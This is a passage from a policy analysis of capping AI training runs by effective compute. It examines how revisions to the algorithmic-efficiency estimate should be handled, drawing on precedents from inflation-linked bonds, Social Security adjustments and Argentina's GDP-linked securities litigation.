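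Corrected source data explained only a minor part of this. In one model, the typical total revision was 2.8% of output. Corrections to the published data typically moved the estimate by 1.2 percentage points, re-estimating the model's parameters moved it by 1.7, and adding data from later quarters moved it by 1.0. Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time estimates would stay unreliable even if the data improved. Models that also used inflation were no more reliable, because they had more parameters that could be misestimated.

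The trend is especially hard to follow when it changes. US growth slowed after 1973, but in their judgement an economist could not reasonably have included that change in the trend before about 1977. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress in language models changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, but their test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. If the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since February 2026 reflects faster algorithmic progress, shrinking new estimates towards the old trend would keep A from rising as it should.

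*The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later study of the central bank's own estimates, finds that revisions are still as large as the gap itself. The largest revisions follow recessions, when economists revise their models, and they change estimates from up to two decades earlier.

The comparison with the output gap is limited because the gap is a small difference between two large quantities, so a modest error in the trend can easily be as big as the whole gap. The logarithm of A, by contrast, grows every year from zero, and the output-gap research does not imply that it will be wrong by 100%. The research does give good reason to expect that better source data alone would not stop the revisions.

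### Too few vintages to run the test

No one can yet tell whether revisions to A are news or noise, because the two versions of the study by Ho and colleagues provide only one pair of vintages, which is too few for a regression. An authority that published A once a year would need 28 years to collect as many first figures as Mankiw and Shapiro had, and longer to collect the revised figures. It would also have to keep its definitions constant, or recalculate the old figures under the new definitions, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis did for the series Mankiw and Shapiro used.

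The authority could create a substitute by applying its current method to data that stop in 2019, then 2020 and so on, and comparing each result with the full-sample estimate. Orphanides and van Norden did something similar to separate hindsight from data revision. The exercise would show how much estimates move as new models appear, but it would miss errors in the source data and any change of method. The estimates would also be very noisy. When Ho and colleagues dropped the transformers from their sample, which removed roughly half the data, the 95% interval for the doubling time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not have shown from those data alone that methods had improved.

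A simpler check would be possible after a few years. Mankiw and Shapiro cite work by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that forecasters in many fields correct their errors too gradually, so one upward revision tends to follow another. If an authority raised its figure for the same year three or four times in a row, it would have some reason to suspect that it was correcting too gradually, and to make its next correction larger.

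Shrinkage also requires a value for m, and there is no obvious choice. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved every nine months. For reinforcement learning, they cite estimates that sample efficiency, which measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute, doubled every 5 to 18 months. Over two years, these rates would give values of A from about 2.5 to 28. That range is too wide to be much help in correcting a first estimate of 9 or even 36. For now, the authority has no better central estimate than the figure from its own method.

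### When a loose cap costs more than a strict one

Even with a perfect forecast of this kind, the authority would still have to decide whether to build in a margin. If revisions are news, the first figure is the best central estimate, but the true value is about as likely to be above it as below it. The decision depends on the relative harm of overestimating and underestimating effective compute.

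Let c be the value of log A that the authority uses to set the cap, and let x be the true value. Suppose the loss is a per unit of difference if x turns out higher than c, which means the cap was too loose, and b per unit if x turns out lower, which means it was too strict.

expected cost = a × E[max(x − c, 0)] + b × E[max(c − x, 0)]

Raising c slightly saves a whenever x is above c and costs b whenever x is below it. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

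a × P(x > c) = b × P(x < c)

P(x < c) = a / (a + b)

So the authority should use the a/(a + b) quantile of log A, the value that the true figure has probability a/(a + b) of falling below. If the two errors are equally harmful, this is the median. If a loose cap is nine times as harmful as a strict one (a = 9b), it is the 90th percentile.

How far this caution lowers the cap depends on how uncertain A is. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over two years, with K at 10²⁶ FLOP, the central estimate gives an A of about 7 and a raw cap of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A doubling time of 4.5 months gives an A of about 40 and a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This higher value is the 97.5th percentile of A, so it is the right choice only if a loose cap is 39 times as harmful as a strict one. The values in between depend on the shape of the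 distribution. The table assumes that the logarithm of the doubling time is normally distributed, with the curve fitted to the median and the 4.5-month end.

| Cost of a loose cap relative to a strict one | Quantile of log A | A after two years | Raw cap (FLOP) | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 7 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Approved |
| 3 times | 75% | 12 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | Refused |
| 9 times | 90% | 20 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | Refused |
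| 39 times | 97.5% | 40 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Refused |

On these figures, the authority would refuse the run in the running example once it judged a loose cap to be slightly more than twice as bad as a strict one. But fewer of the runs it approved would later turn out to exceed K. If a developer trains right up to the cap, the chance that the true value of A puts the run over K is one in two for a cap set at the median and one in ten for a cap set at the 90th percentile.

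The gap between the central cap and the cautious cap also widens with time, because an error in the yearly rate compounds. The cap at the 90th percentile is 2.7 times lower than the central one after two years, and more than seven times lower after four years with the same uncertainty about the rate.

These probabilities are only as reliable as the interval they are based on, which does not account for changes of method. A margin set at the 90th percentile, with A at 20, would have covered the value of 15 from the study's conference version but not the value of 36 from benchmark scores.

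Estimates of the output gap give some idea of how far stated intervals can fall short. Orphanides and van Norden checked the intervals for four models and found that revisions to two of them were significantly larger than the intervals implied. The typical revision was 1.5 times the stated standard error in one of these models and three times in the other. If an authority understated its uncertainty about log A by the same factors, and errors followed a bell curve around its estimate, a margin meant to be enough nine times in ten would be enough about four times in five in the first case and two times in three in the second. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* finds that published measures of uncertainty about the Eurozone's output gap can also be unreliable.

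Allowing for a wider interval can push the cap too low. Ho and colleagues pooled equations to get an interval whose fast end is a doubling time of 1.5 months. At that rate, A after two years is 65,536 and the raw cap is 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. One A100 chip running at its rated speed could perform that many operations in about eight weeks. No regulator could enforce such a limit, and it would ban an enormous amount of harmless work. An authority that wanted to allow for changes of method would have to decide which ones were plausible enough to count, and statistics are of limited help in deciding that.

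The values of a and b are political judgements about how to weigh the harm a dangerous model might do against the benefits lost by delaying or forbidding a useful one. People who agree on every estimate of A can still disagree about a and b by a factor of ten. An authority that uses the central estimate is still making this judgement, because under this rule the central estimate is right only when a and b are equal. The rule also assumes that the loss from an error is proportional to the log error. If the danger rises steeply once models pass some level of capability, a large error on the permissive side does more harm than the rule allows for, and the margin should be wider. But legislators may already have set K low to be safe, and using a high quantile of A would then count the same caution twice.

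A cautious cap will also usually prove stricter than necessary, and one set at the 90th percentile will do so nine times in ten, by design. If the central estimate proves correct, every refused run between 5.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was within the limit the legislature intended. The authority can reduce these unnecessary refusals by learning more about A. If better data halved the spread in the doubling time and left its median at 8.4 months, the cap at the 90th percentile would rise from 5.1 × 10²⁴ to 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with no change in a or b. The prospect of a higher cap would give developers some reason to disclose their training compute, despite the risk of tightening their own cap.

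## How do other laws treat a figure that is revised after it has taken legal effect?

Governments have long tied bond payments, pensions and tax brackets to official statistics, so they have had to decide what to do when a statistic turns out to be wrong. The US Treasury decided in advance to keep using the figure first published for its inflation-linked bonds. When an error in the price index used for those bonds caused pensioners to be underpaid, Congress passed a law to pay them the difference. Argentina promised investors payments that depended on its economic growth and then changed how it measured growth. A dispute over one year's payment was still unsettled more than a decade later.

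### Bonds that keep the first figure

The Treasury's inflation-linked bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their principal follows the consumer price index (CPI), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each month:

adjusted principal = original principal × (CPI now / CPI when the bond was issued)

Both CPI values are about three months old, which gives the Bureau time to publish them. In an example from the terms, in the US Treasury's *Appendix B to Part 356* (2013), an investor buys a $100,000 note when the CPI is 164. Six months later the CPI is 166.2, so the principal has risen to $101,341, and the half-yearly interest at 3⅞% a year is $1,963.48.

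If the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises a CPI figure it has already reported, the US Treasury promises to "continue to use the previously reported (unrevised) CPI". The Treasury's *Appendix C to Part 359* has the same rule for inflation-linked savings bonds, which are sold mainly to households.

The rule mattered in September 2000, when the Bureau raised its CPI figures for January to August of that year, by 0.1 points in most months. The Treasury said payments on savings bonds would not change, according to News on 6's *U-S inflation rate adjusted upward due to error* (2000). The CPI was then about 172, so a 0.1-point increase was worth roughly $58 on $100,000 of TIPS principal.

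For most TIPS holders this shortfall was temporary. The formula uses only the CPI at issue and the latest one, so the principal caught up once the Bureau published correct figures for later months. Investors lost money only on payments or sales based on the wrong figures. Anyone who bought a new bond whose starting CPI came from those figures gained slightly, because that CPI would remain too low until the bond matured.

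The Treasury also has a rule for a figure that never arrives. If the Bureau has not reported a month's CPI by the end of the following month, the Treasury assumes that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the latest twelve months on record:

estimated CPI = C × (C / C₋₁₂)^(1/12)

Here C is the last reported CPI and C₋₁₂ is the CPI from twelve months earlier. The Treasury keeps this estimate even if the Bureau later publishes the real figure. The Treasury may use the real figure only to estimate other missing months.

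The Treasury first had to estimate a missing CPI figure for its inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) in November 2025, after a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without a CPI for October. The formula gave a monthly rise of 0.248%, or about 3% a year, according to TipsWatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025). NISA Investment Advisors' *TIPS Fallback Plan for First ever Missed CPI Report* (2025) puts the TIPS market at about $1.5 trillion. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate would therefore have misstated the total principal by about $1.5 billion until the next reported figure replaced it.

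Different terms apply when the index itself changes. If the Bureau rebases the CPI to a different year, the Treasury keeps using the old base for existing bonds as long as the Bureau publishes it. The Treasury must replace the index with an appropriate alternative if the Bureau discontinues it, or if the Treasury Secretary judges that a fundamental change to it is materially adverse to investors. The Treasury consults the Bureau about the replacement, but the Secretary's decision is final. The terms don't give the government equivalent protection if a change in the index favours investors.

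The Treasury gives up very little by ignoring revisions, because the CPI is rarely revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Revisions in January to August 2000 CPI Data* that the CPI, unlike many statistical series, is final when first issued. The Bureau had corrected some part of the CPI seven times in the previous ten years, but it had not changed the national all-items index since December 1974. An authority that ignored revisions to the efficiency factor, A, would give up much more, because one change of method could move A from 9 to 36.

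US income tax is a closer comparison because it relies on an index that the Bureau does revise routinely. In December 2017 Congress switched the yearly adjustment of tax brackets to the chained CPI, which accounts for how people change their spending when prices change. The Bureau publishes initial and interim values of this index before the final ones. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group, some of the final values are not available when the government has to adjust the brackets, so it uses provisional ones. Congress accepted this drawback because it wanted a more accurate measure of the cost of living and expected the switch to bring in more revenue.

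### Pensioners who were paid the difference

The CPI revision of September 2000 corrected an error in how the Bureau's software adjusted rents for air conditioning. The Bureau tracks rents in a sample of homes and adjusts them when the equipment changes, so that a higher rent for a better-equipped home does not count as inflation. When a home gained central air conditioning, the software correctly subtracted its value from the new rent. When a home lost central air conditioning, the software should have added the value back, but it subtracted it instead. The error began in January 1999, and an analyst noticed it in June 2000 while looking at the records of a single home.

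The Bureau recalculated the index back to the start of the error but reissued only the figures for 2000. The national all-items index for 1999 was never off by more than 0.1 points, which was too little to require republication under the Bureau's policy. The Bureau also had a presumption against revisions reaching far into the past.

At first, the correction affected only future benefits. A Social Security spokeswoman said it would add about 82 cents a month to the average retiree's payment from January 2001. But the increase that pensioners had been receiving since January 2000 was based on the 1999 figures, which the Bureau had not revised.

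That increase was 2.4%, and with correct data it would have been 2.5%. Social Security compares the average CPI for wage earners and clerical workers from July to September with the average for the same months a year earlier, and rounds the increase to a tenth of a percent. In 1999 the July and August figures were correct, but the September figure was 164.7 when it should have been 164.8. The error lowered the three-month average by about 0.02%, which was enough to lower the rounded increase by 0.1 percentage points.

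The same kind of rounding kept the error from affecting another pension, the tier II benefit for retired US railroad workers, which rises by 32.5% of the increase in the CPI. The published figures gave a rise of 0.78% and the corrected ones 0.81%, and both round to 0.8%. The Railroad Retirement Board therefore left tier II unchanged and corrected only tier I, which follows the Social Security increase. Whether an error changed a benefit depended less on the size of the error than on how close the result was to a rounding point.

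No existing rule required the government to make up the shortfall, so Congress added one in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2001. Congress told the White House's Office of Management and Budget to find out which federal benefits had fallen short because of the 1999 error, and then to direct the agencies to compensate people "to the extent practicable and feasible".

OMB's *Adjustments for Consumer Price Index Computation Error for 1999* (2001) lists the published and correct CPI side by side for every month of 1999. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never reissued the 1999 series, so the government had one set of figures on the public record and another for working out what it owed. The bulletin, dated 16 January, gave agencies until 19 January to send in their plans.

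OMB offered agencies two ways to calculate the payments. They could work out each person's exact shortfall, or use a simpler method for the first year that rounded up. Someone who had lost up to $1 a month would get $12 for the year, and someone who had lost between $1 and $2 would get $24. Under both methods, the agency would then recalculate the regular benefit with the correct CPI.

The Social Security Administration (2001) was due to send one-time payments to about 50 million people on 16 July 2001. Most would receive up to $19, or $1 for each month from January 2000 to July 2001. The agency would pay the corrected monthly benefit from August.

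The Social Security Administration did not reopen the old payments. Its staff manual page *July 2001 COLA* (2004) says that payments based on the 2.4% increase are "considered to be correct" and stay in the records as paid. The agency paid the extra money separately under another law, so it could compensate people without treating millions of past decisions as invalid.

The cost of the correction alone is hard to establish. OMB (2001) estimated that the whole Act would add $691 million in 2001, and about $410 million in each of the next four years, to the part of federal spending that includes Social Security, but it did not give a separate figure for the CPI error. The payments would have cost $950 million if all 50 million people had received $19, but many received less.

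The error was also easy to correct because the government owed the money and could afford it, the amounts were small, and the agencies knew how much each person had received. Congress dealt only with shortfalls, so the Act does not show whether it would have asked 50 million people to return a dollar a month if they had been overpaid.

### Argentina's growth-linked debt

In 2005 Argentina restructured about $94 billion of debt after a default, and its creditors reportedly lost about 75%. Some thought the government's growth forecasts were too pessimistic. To win them over, Argentina added securities that would pay out for years of strong growth up to 2034. It issued more on materially the same terms in 2010.

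The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms of securities linked to Argentina's gross domestic product (GDP). A chart gave a base-case GDP figure for every year from 2005 to 2034. Holders would be paid for a given year only if GDP was above the base case and had grown faster than the base case since the year before. They would then share 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the base case, measured in that year's prices. Total payments could not exceed 48% of the securities' notional value.

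The chart was in 1993 pesos because INDEC, the national statistics institute, measured real GDP at 1993 prices to keep inflation from counting as growth. The base year also determines which goods and services count, how much weight each gets and how statisticians measure them, and these choices go out of date. International guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years, so both sides could expect several changes before the securities expired.

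A new base year can change growth rates considerably. Argentina's economy grew by 6.76% in 2008 at 1993 prices, but by only 3.10% at 2004 prices. The terms therefore provided for an adjustment if INDEC changed the base year:

adjusted base case for a year = chart figure × (GDP in new prices / GDP in 1993 prices)

INDEC made the change in March 2014, when it published GDP for 2013 at 2004 prices. It had already published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices and had the data for the fourth, but it never released a full-year figure on the old basis. Growth in 2013 was 2.93% on the new basis.

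The Ministry of Economy adjusted the chart once, multiplying every year's figure by the same fraction. This raised the level of the base case but left its growth rate for 2013 at 3.22%. Because growth of 2.93% was below that rate, the government announced in December 2014 that it would pay nothing for 2013.

Four investors sued in London. They argued that the fraction had to be recalculated for each year, using that year's GDP in both sets of prices. Let N be GDP in new prices, O be GDP in 1993 prices and B be the chart figure. On the investors' reading, the growth condition for 2013 was:

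N₂₀₁₃ / N₂₀₁₂ > (B₂₀₁₃ × N₂₀₁₃ / O₂₀₁₃) / (B₂₀₁₂ × N₂₀₁₂ / O₂₀₁₂)

The new-price figures cancel, which leaves:

O₂₀₁₃ / O₂₀₁₂ > B₂₀₁₃ / B₂₀₁₂

So the investors would be paid if growth at 1993 prices had been above 3.22%, whatever the new series showed. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary, agreed with this reading. He wrote on Twitter in 2014 that the adjusted base case had grown by only about 1.38% in 2013 and that the investors should be paid. His figure and INDEC's 2.93% together imply growth of about 4.8% at 1993 prices.

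The investors won *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023) in the High Court of Justice. Mr Justice Picken ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion, plus interest from 15 December 2014 at two percentage points above Euribor, a benchmark interest rate, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion* (2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024.

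Argentina had serious arguments for its reading. It would have based the test on a more current picture of the economy, and investors would usually have known in advance how much growth they needed. The other reading tied payments to 1993 methods until the securities expired. It also required INDEC to maintain an obsolete series, which the expert witnesses agreed no statistical institution in the world had ever done.

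Argentina also argued that it might have to pay during a recession. Its expert, Eduardo Borensztein, gave an example in which GDP fell by 10% at 2004 prices but grew by 3.3% at 1993 prices. Lord Justice Popplewell, who wrote the appeal judgment, gave the example little weight because it required a gap of 13.3 percentage points between the two series, and the gap had never been much more than 3.5 points in data going back to 1950.

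The investors' main practical argument was that Argentina controlled the timing. If INDEC had published the 2013 figures at 1993 prices and changed the base year in 2014, a payment for 2013 would have been due. Argentina replied that the law already barred it from choosing a date arbitrarily or in bad faith. Popplewell agreed that this reduced the danger, but a government with two reasonable dates could still pick the cheaper one. He thought investors might sensibly have wanted terms that removed that temptation.

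He also accepted that the parties could sensibly have chosen Argentina's reading, and that it might be preferable in several respects, but he rejected it because of the contract's wording. The adjustment applied if the base year was different "at any time", which he took to cover every year after the change, and the fraction always referred to "constant 1993 prices". The text did not specify a single year from which to calculate a permanent adjustment. A court can correct an obvious drafting mistake only if the result is absurd or irrational and it is clear what the parties meant to write, and neither condition was met here.

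INDEC therefore had to keep producing the old figures. The contract did not mention this duty, but both sides accepted that Argentina had to publish whatever data was needed for the securities to work. Popplewell found that maintaining the old series would not be unduly difficult or expensive.

Economists had considered the problem before Argentina issued the securities. In 2004, Borensztein and a co-author recommended that growth-linked bonds ignore data revisions made after a set date. The same year, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could keep calculating GDP by the old method until the contracts expired. The first proposal deals with new data and the second with new methods. A contract may need both, because a cutoff date for revisions does not help if statisticians stop producing the figure.

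In 2016, INDEC lowered its estimate of 2013 growth at 2004 prices from 2.93% to 2.3%. Under the accepted interpretation, this revision could not affect whether a payment was due, because the figures at 2004 prices cancel out of both conditions.

The judgment interprets one contract under English law, so it does not establish that old methods are generally better than new ones. By contrast, Argentina won a parallel case in New York. Judge Loretta Preska held that six hedge funds' claims for $650 million for the same year were barred, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that represented Argentina.

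In October 2024 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported that Argentina then had 45 days to pay or face enforcement. Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the two sides had still not resumed talks over the judgment and that Argentina was also facing new claims.

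### Who bore the error

| Case | What went wrong or changed | Who bore the cost | Could money repair it? | Was there a rule beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-linked bonds, 2000 | CPI too low by 0.1–0.2 points | Investors paid on the wrong figures | Yes, but the terms ruled it out | Yes |
| Inflation-linked bonds, 2025 | No CPI for October | Investors or the Treasury, depending on the true figure | Yes, but the terms ruled it out | Yes |
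| US tax brackets | Final index values not yet available | Taxpayers or the government, depending on the revision | Yes | Yes |
| Social Security, 2000–2001 | Increase too low by 0.1 percentage points | Pensioners, then the government | Yes, and the government paid | No, Congress passed a law |
| Argentina, 2013 | New base year for GDP | Investors, unless Argentina pays | Yes, with interest | Yes, but the parties disagreed about its meaning |

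The Treasury had written a rule in advance, so in 2000 it only had to announce that it would follow that rule. Social Security needed an Act of Congress and did not repay pensioners until 18 months after the first low payment. Argentina also had a rule, negotiated with lawyers on both sides, but it still led to years of litigation because the text did not make clear enough to both parties how to carry the threshold over to the new series. The Treasury's terms are simpler partly because they rarely have to deal with a change that large.

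The cases also show that a small error can have large effects when a law contains a threshold. An error of a tenth of an index point in one month changed the benefits of about 50 million people. In Argentina, the government owed either nothing or €1.3 billion, depending on which of two defensible methods was used to adjust a chart.

In every case, though, the harm was financial. A government that has paid too little can pay the rest later, and interest can make up for much of the delay. An authority that wrongly refused a training run could likewise compensate the developer for its losses, though it could not give back the time. A wrongful approval is harder to correct, because once training is complete, the model exists, and its developer may already have released it or used it to build others. A fine could take away the developer's profit, but it would not remove the capability that the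 cap was meant to prevent.

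## Should a compute cap use the figure published at the time or the latest one?

A law that caps effective compute has to state which estimate of the efficiency factor, A, applies to a run. Under a vintage rule, the authority judges a run by the estimate in force when it approved the run, even if it later revises that estimate. Under a current-data rule, it judges every run by its latest estimate. Both rules apply the latest estimate to new applicants, so the choice matters only for runs the authority has already decided. Existing laws and draft treaties count raw operations, so none of them has had to choose.

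### The case for the original figure

A developer can control how many operations a training run uses, but not how researchers later revise the published figure. If the cap uses the figure published at the time, the developer can work out whether a run is lawful before spending any money on it. If the cap uses the latest figure, a lawful run could become unlawful because an unrelated company disclosed its training compute.

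The principle at stake is legal certainty, which means that people must be able to know what the law requires when they act. Heim and Koessler use it to interpret the EU's AI Act, which covers models that match "the most advanced" ones. They read this as whichever models are the most advanced at any given time, because legislators who meant the models of a particular moment would have named that moment. By the same reasoning, legislators who want an old value of A to govern old approvals should write that into the law.

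A vintage rule also keeps disputes about data out of enforcement, because the authority only has to count operations. Larsen and Dean estimate that robust auditing could limit the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6%, even if the company tried to mislead the auditors. Their figure concerns how a company divides its compute between activities, not the size of a single run, but it suggests how accurate auditors could be. Nobody can estimate A nearly as well. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* reports a 60-fold yearly gain, but that figure is an average across capability levels, weighted by the analyst's own judgement. A developer accused of exceeding a current-data cap could dispute the estimate by hiring an expert who preferred other weights.

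Much of the evidence may also be secret. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR was not estimating A, but a dispute about A would involve similar evidence. Under a current-data rule, a court might have to pick a number from such a range to decide whether a finished run had broken the law.

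The current-data rule would also give companies another reason to keep their training compute secret. Under a vintage rule, a disclosure that raises A tightens only a company's future caps, but under a current-data rule it could also put the company's past runs over the limit.

### The case for the latest figure

The cap is meant to limit how capable new models become, and a model is no less capable because the authority underestimated A when it approved the run. In the running example, the run of 10²⁵ FLOP comes to 3.6 times K after the revision, so the developer has a valid permit for a model that the legislators meant to prevent.

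A vintage rule also makes the outcome depend on timing. If two developers have identical plans, the authority may approve the one that applies the day before an upward revision and refuse the one that applies the day after. Developers could exploit this, because they know their own methods better than the authority does. A developer whose methods have improved sixfold a year has good reason to think that an official rate of threefold is too low, and to apply before the authority raises it. A developer that expects A to fall can wait. The authority would therefore approve more oversized runs than if applications arrived at random. The judge in the Argentine bond case had a similar worry about a government that could choose when to change its statistics.

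Errors could also be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They say another such innovation could come with little warning. If the authority took a year to notice one of that size, a run approved in the meantime at 0.9 times K could really be at 6.5 times K. Heim and Koessler think the relationship between compute and risk might change gradually, in which case the vintage rule would do less damage.

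Under a current-data rule, developers would have a reason to stay well below the cap. A developer that thinks A might rise from 9 to 36 would have to stay below 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the published limit, to be safe from that revision. This puts the risk of a revision on the developer, which knows the most about its own methods. But the developer would choose its margin by comparing the value of a larger run with the penalty it might face, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe, so the margin could be too small for dangerous models and larger than necessary for harmless ones.

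### Both rules in the running example

Suppose five developers apply on the same day, for runs of 2 × 10²⁴, 5 × 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K is 10²⁶ and the published value of A is 9, so the authority approves the three smallest runs and refuses the others. A year later, it revises A for that date.

| Revision of A | Mistakes in the original decisions | Vintage rule | Current-data rule |
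|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 36 | Two runs wrongly allowed (5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵) | Both stay lawful, and the public bears the risk | Both are over the cap. The developers lose what they have spent if training is still under way; if it has finished, the public bears the risk |
| 9 to 4 | One run wrongly refused (2 × 10²⁵) | The developer may reapply but has lost a year | The same |

Both rules lead to the same mistakes on the day of the decision, because the authority has only one figure to use. A current-data rule can reduce the damage afterwards, but only if the revision comes before training ends. At their rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over five weeks, and even at a third of that speed they would need less than four months. A revision a year later would come too late to stop the run. With a thousand chips, the same run would take at least a year and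 might still be under way. The current-data rule therefore works best against slow runs by developers with few chips, who may not be the developers the authority worries about most.

The latest figure may also be wrong. If the authority raised A from 9 to 36, halted the 10²⁵ FLOP run and then lowered A back to 9, the halt would have been unnecessary.

After a downward revision, the rules hardly differ. If progress was really twofold a year, A reaches 8 in the third year and the raw cap is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The refused developer can't go ahead with its old plan for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because with the newer methods the run would come to 1.6 times K. But it now needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much, to reach the capability it originally wanted, and the authority would approve that run, so the refusal has only delayed the developer.

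### When the cap falls in a day

Suppose the authority corrects A from 9 to 36 within weeks of first publishing it, before methods have changed much. The raw cap for new runs immediately falls from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whichever rule applies to old runs. A developer that had leased enough chips to reach the old cap in four months could now train for only one month before reaching the new cap.

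Developers already have to plan for a falling cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at threefold progress a year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a fourfold drop would take about 15 months, and developers would know it was coming. A late correction causes a larger drop. One made in the third year would cut the cap from 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 4.6 × 10²³, an eighth of its previous level.

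The authority could apply the whole correction immediately. That would stop it from approving any more oversized runs, but it would hurt developers who had already bought chips and prepared data for runs they had not yet started.

A phase-in would give those developers time to adjust. Suppose the authority makes the fourfold correction in four equal steps, one on the day of the revision and one every three months after that:

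raw cap = K × 4^(1 − n/4) / Aₜ

Here n is the number of steps so far and Aₜ is the revised estimate for that date. The table assumes that methods keep improving sixfold a year and that the authority updates A at each step.

| Time since the revision | Aₜ | Raw cap, immediate change (FLOP) | Raw cap, phase-in (FLOP) | Largest run allowed in the phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × K |
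| 3 months | 56 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × K |
| 6 months | 88 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × K |
| 9 months | 138 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | K |

The authority has to phase in only the correction and apply new progress in full. If it instead lowered the raw cap from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ in four steps, the cap would fall more slowly than A rose, and the largest permitted run would rise from 2.8 to 3.8 times K.

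Even with a well-designed phase-in, the authority knowingly approves runs over K for nine months, and developers have a strong reason to apply early. A phase-in is easier to defend when a revision loosens the cap. If the authority raised the cap slowly from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the next estimate reversed the change, it would have approved fewer oversized runs than if it had raised the cap at once. But if the revisions were mostly noise, tightening at once and loosening slowly would keep the cap below its intended level on average.

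The authority could also use a tolerance band, leaving the cap alone unless A changes by more than a set factor. A band of 6%, the auditing error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve, would cover a revision from 9 to about 9.5. The two versions of the study by Ho and colleagues differ by a factor of 2.1 after two years, so even a twofold band would not cover that change.

A twofold band would also create a new threshold. A revision from 9 to 17 would leave the cap unchanged, although a run at the cap would now come to 1.9 times K. A revision from 9 to 19 would cut the cap by more than half, to 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Small revisions can also add up, so the authority should compare each new estimate with the one that set the cap. If it compared each estimate only with the previous one, three successive 50% increases could more than triple A without changing the cap. A band avoids constant small changes,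 but one wide enough for a fourfold revision would allow runs at four times K.

### Why K may need revising too

Legislators may choose K based on a model they already know. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if it has concluded that models like OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra need regulation. If K comes from a known model, a revision to A can also change that model's effective compute. An authority that corrects A for new runs but leaves K alone would then accidentally change how strict the cap is.

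Suppose the legislators in the running example wanted to prevent anything more capable than a particular model, M. Its developer trained it one year after the reference year, with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The authority estimated A at 3 for that date, which put M's effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the legislators set K at 10²⁶.

If progress was really sixfold a year, A at M's date was 6 and M's effective compute was 2 × 10²⁶. If K stayed at 10²⁶, the authority would hold new models to half of M's effective compute, which is stricter than the legislators intended. To keep M as the standard, the authority would have to restate K as 2 × 10²⁶.

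Let C be the FLOP used to train M and A_M the efficiency factor at its date. Then K = C × A_M, and the cap for new runs is:

raw cap = K / Aₜ = C / (Aₜ / A_M)

So if K is restated, only progress since M affects the cap, and any error in the estimate of earlier progress cancels out.

| Estimated progress per year | A at M's date | A for new runs | Restated K (FLOP) | Raw cap if K stays at 10²⁶ | Raw cap with K restated |
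|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (as first published) | 3 | 9 | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× (revised up) | 6 | 36 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2× (revised down) | 2 | 4 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

Failing to restate K accounts for a factor of two in the cap's fourfold fall after the upward revision. After the downward revision, failing to restate K would allow runs with 1.5 times M's effective compute. Restating K still leaves the approved run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the cap, but at 1.8 times K instead of 3.6 times.

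Legislators could avoid most of this problem by making M's year the reference year, so that A_M is always 1. K would then depend only on the estimate of M's training compute, which could still be wrong. If M's developer disclosed that it had used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the raw cap should fall threefold, even if the estimate of progress since then stayed the same.

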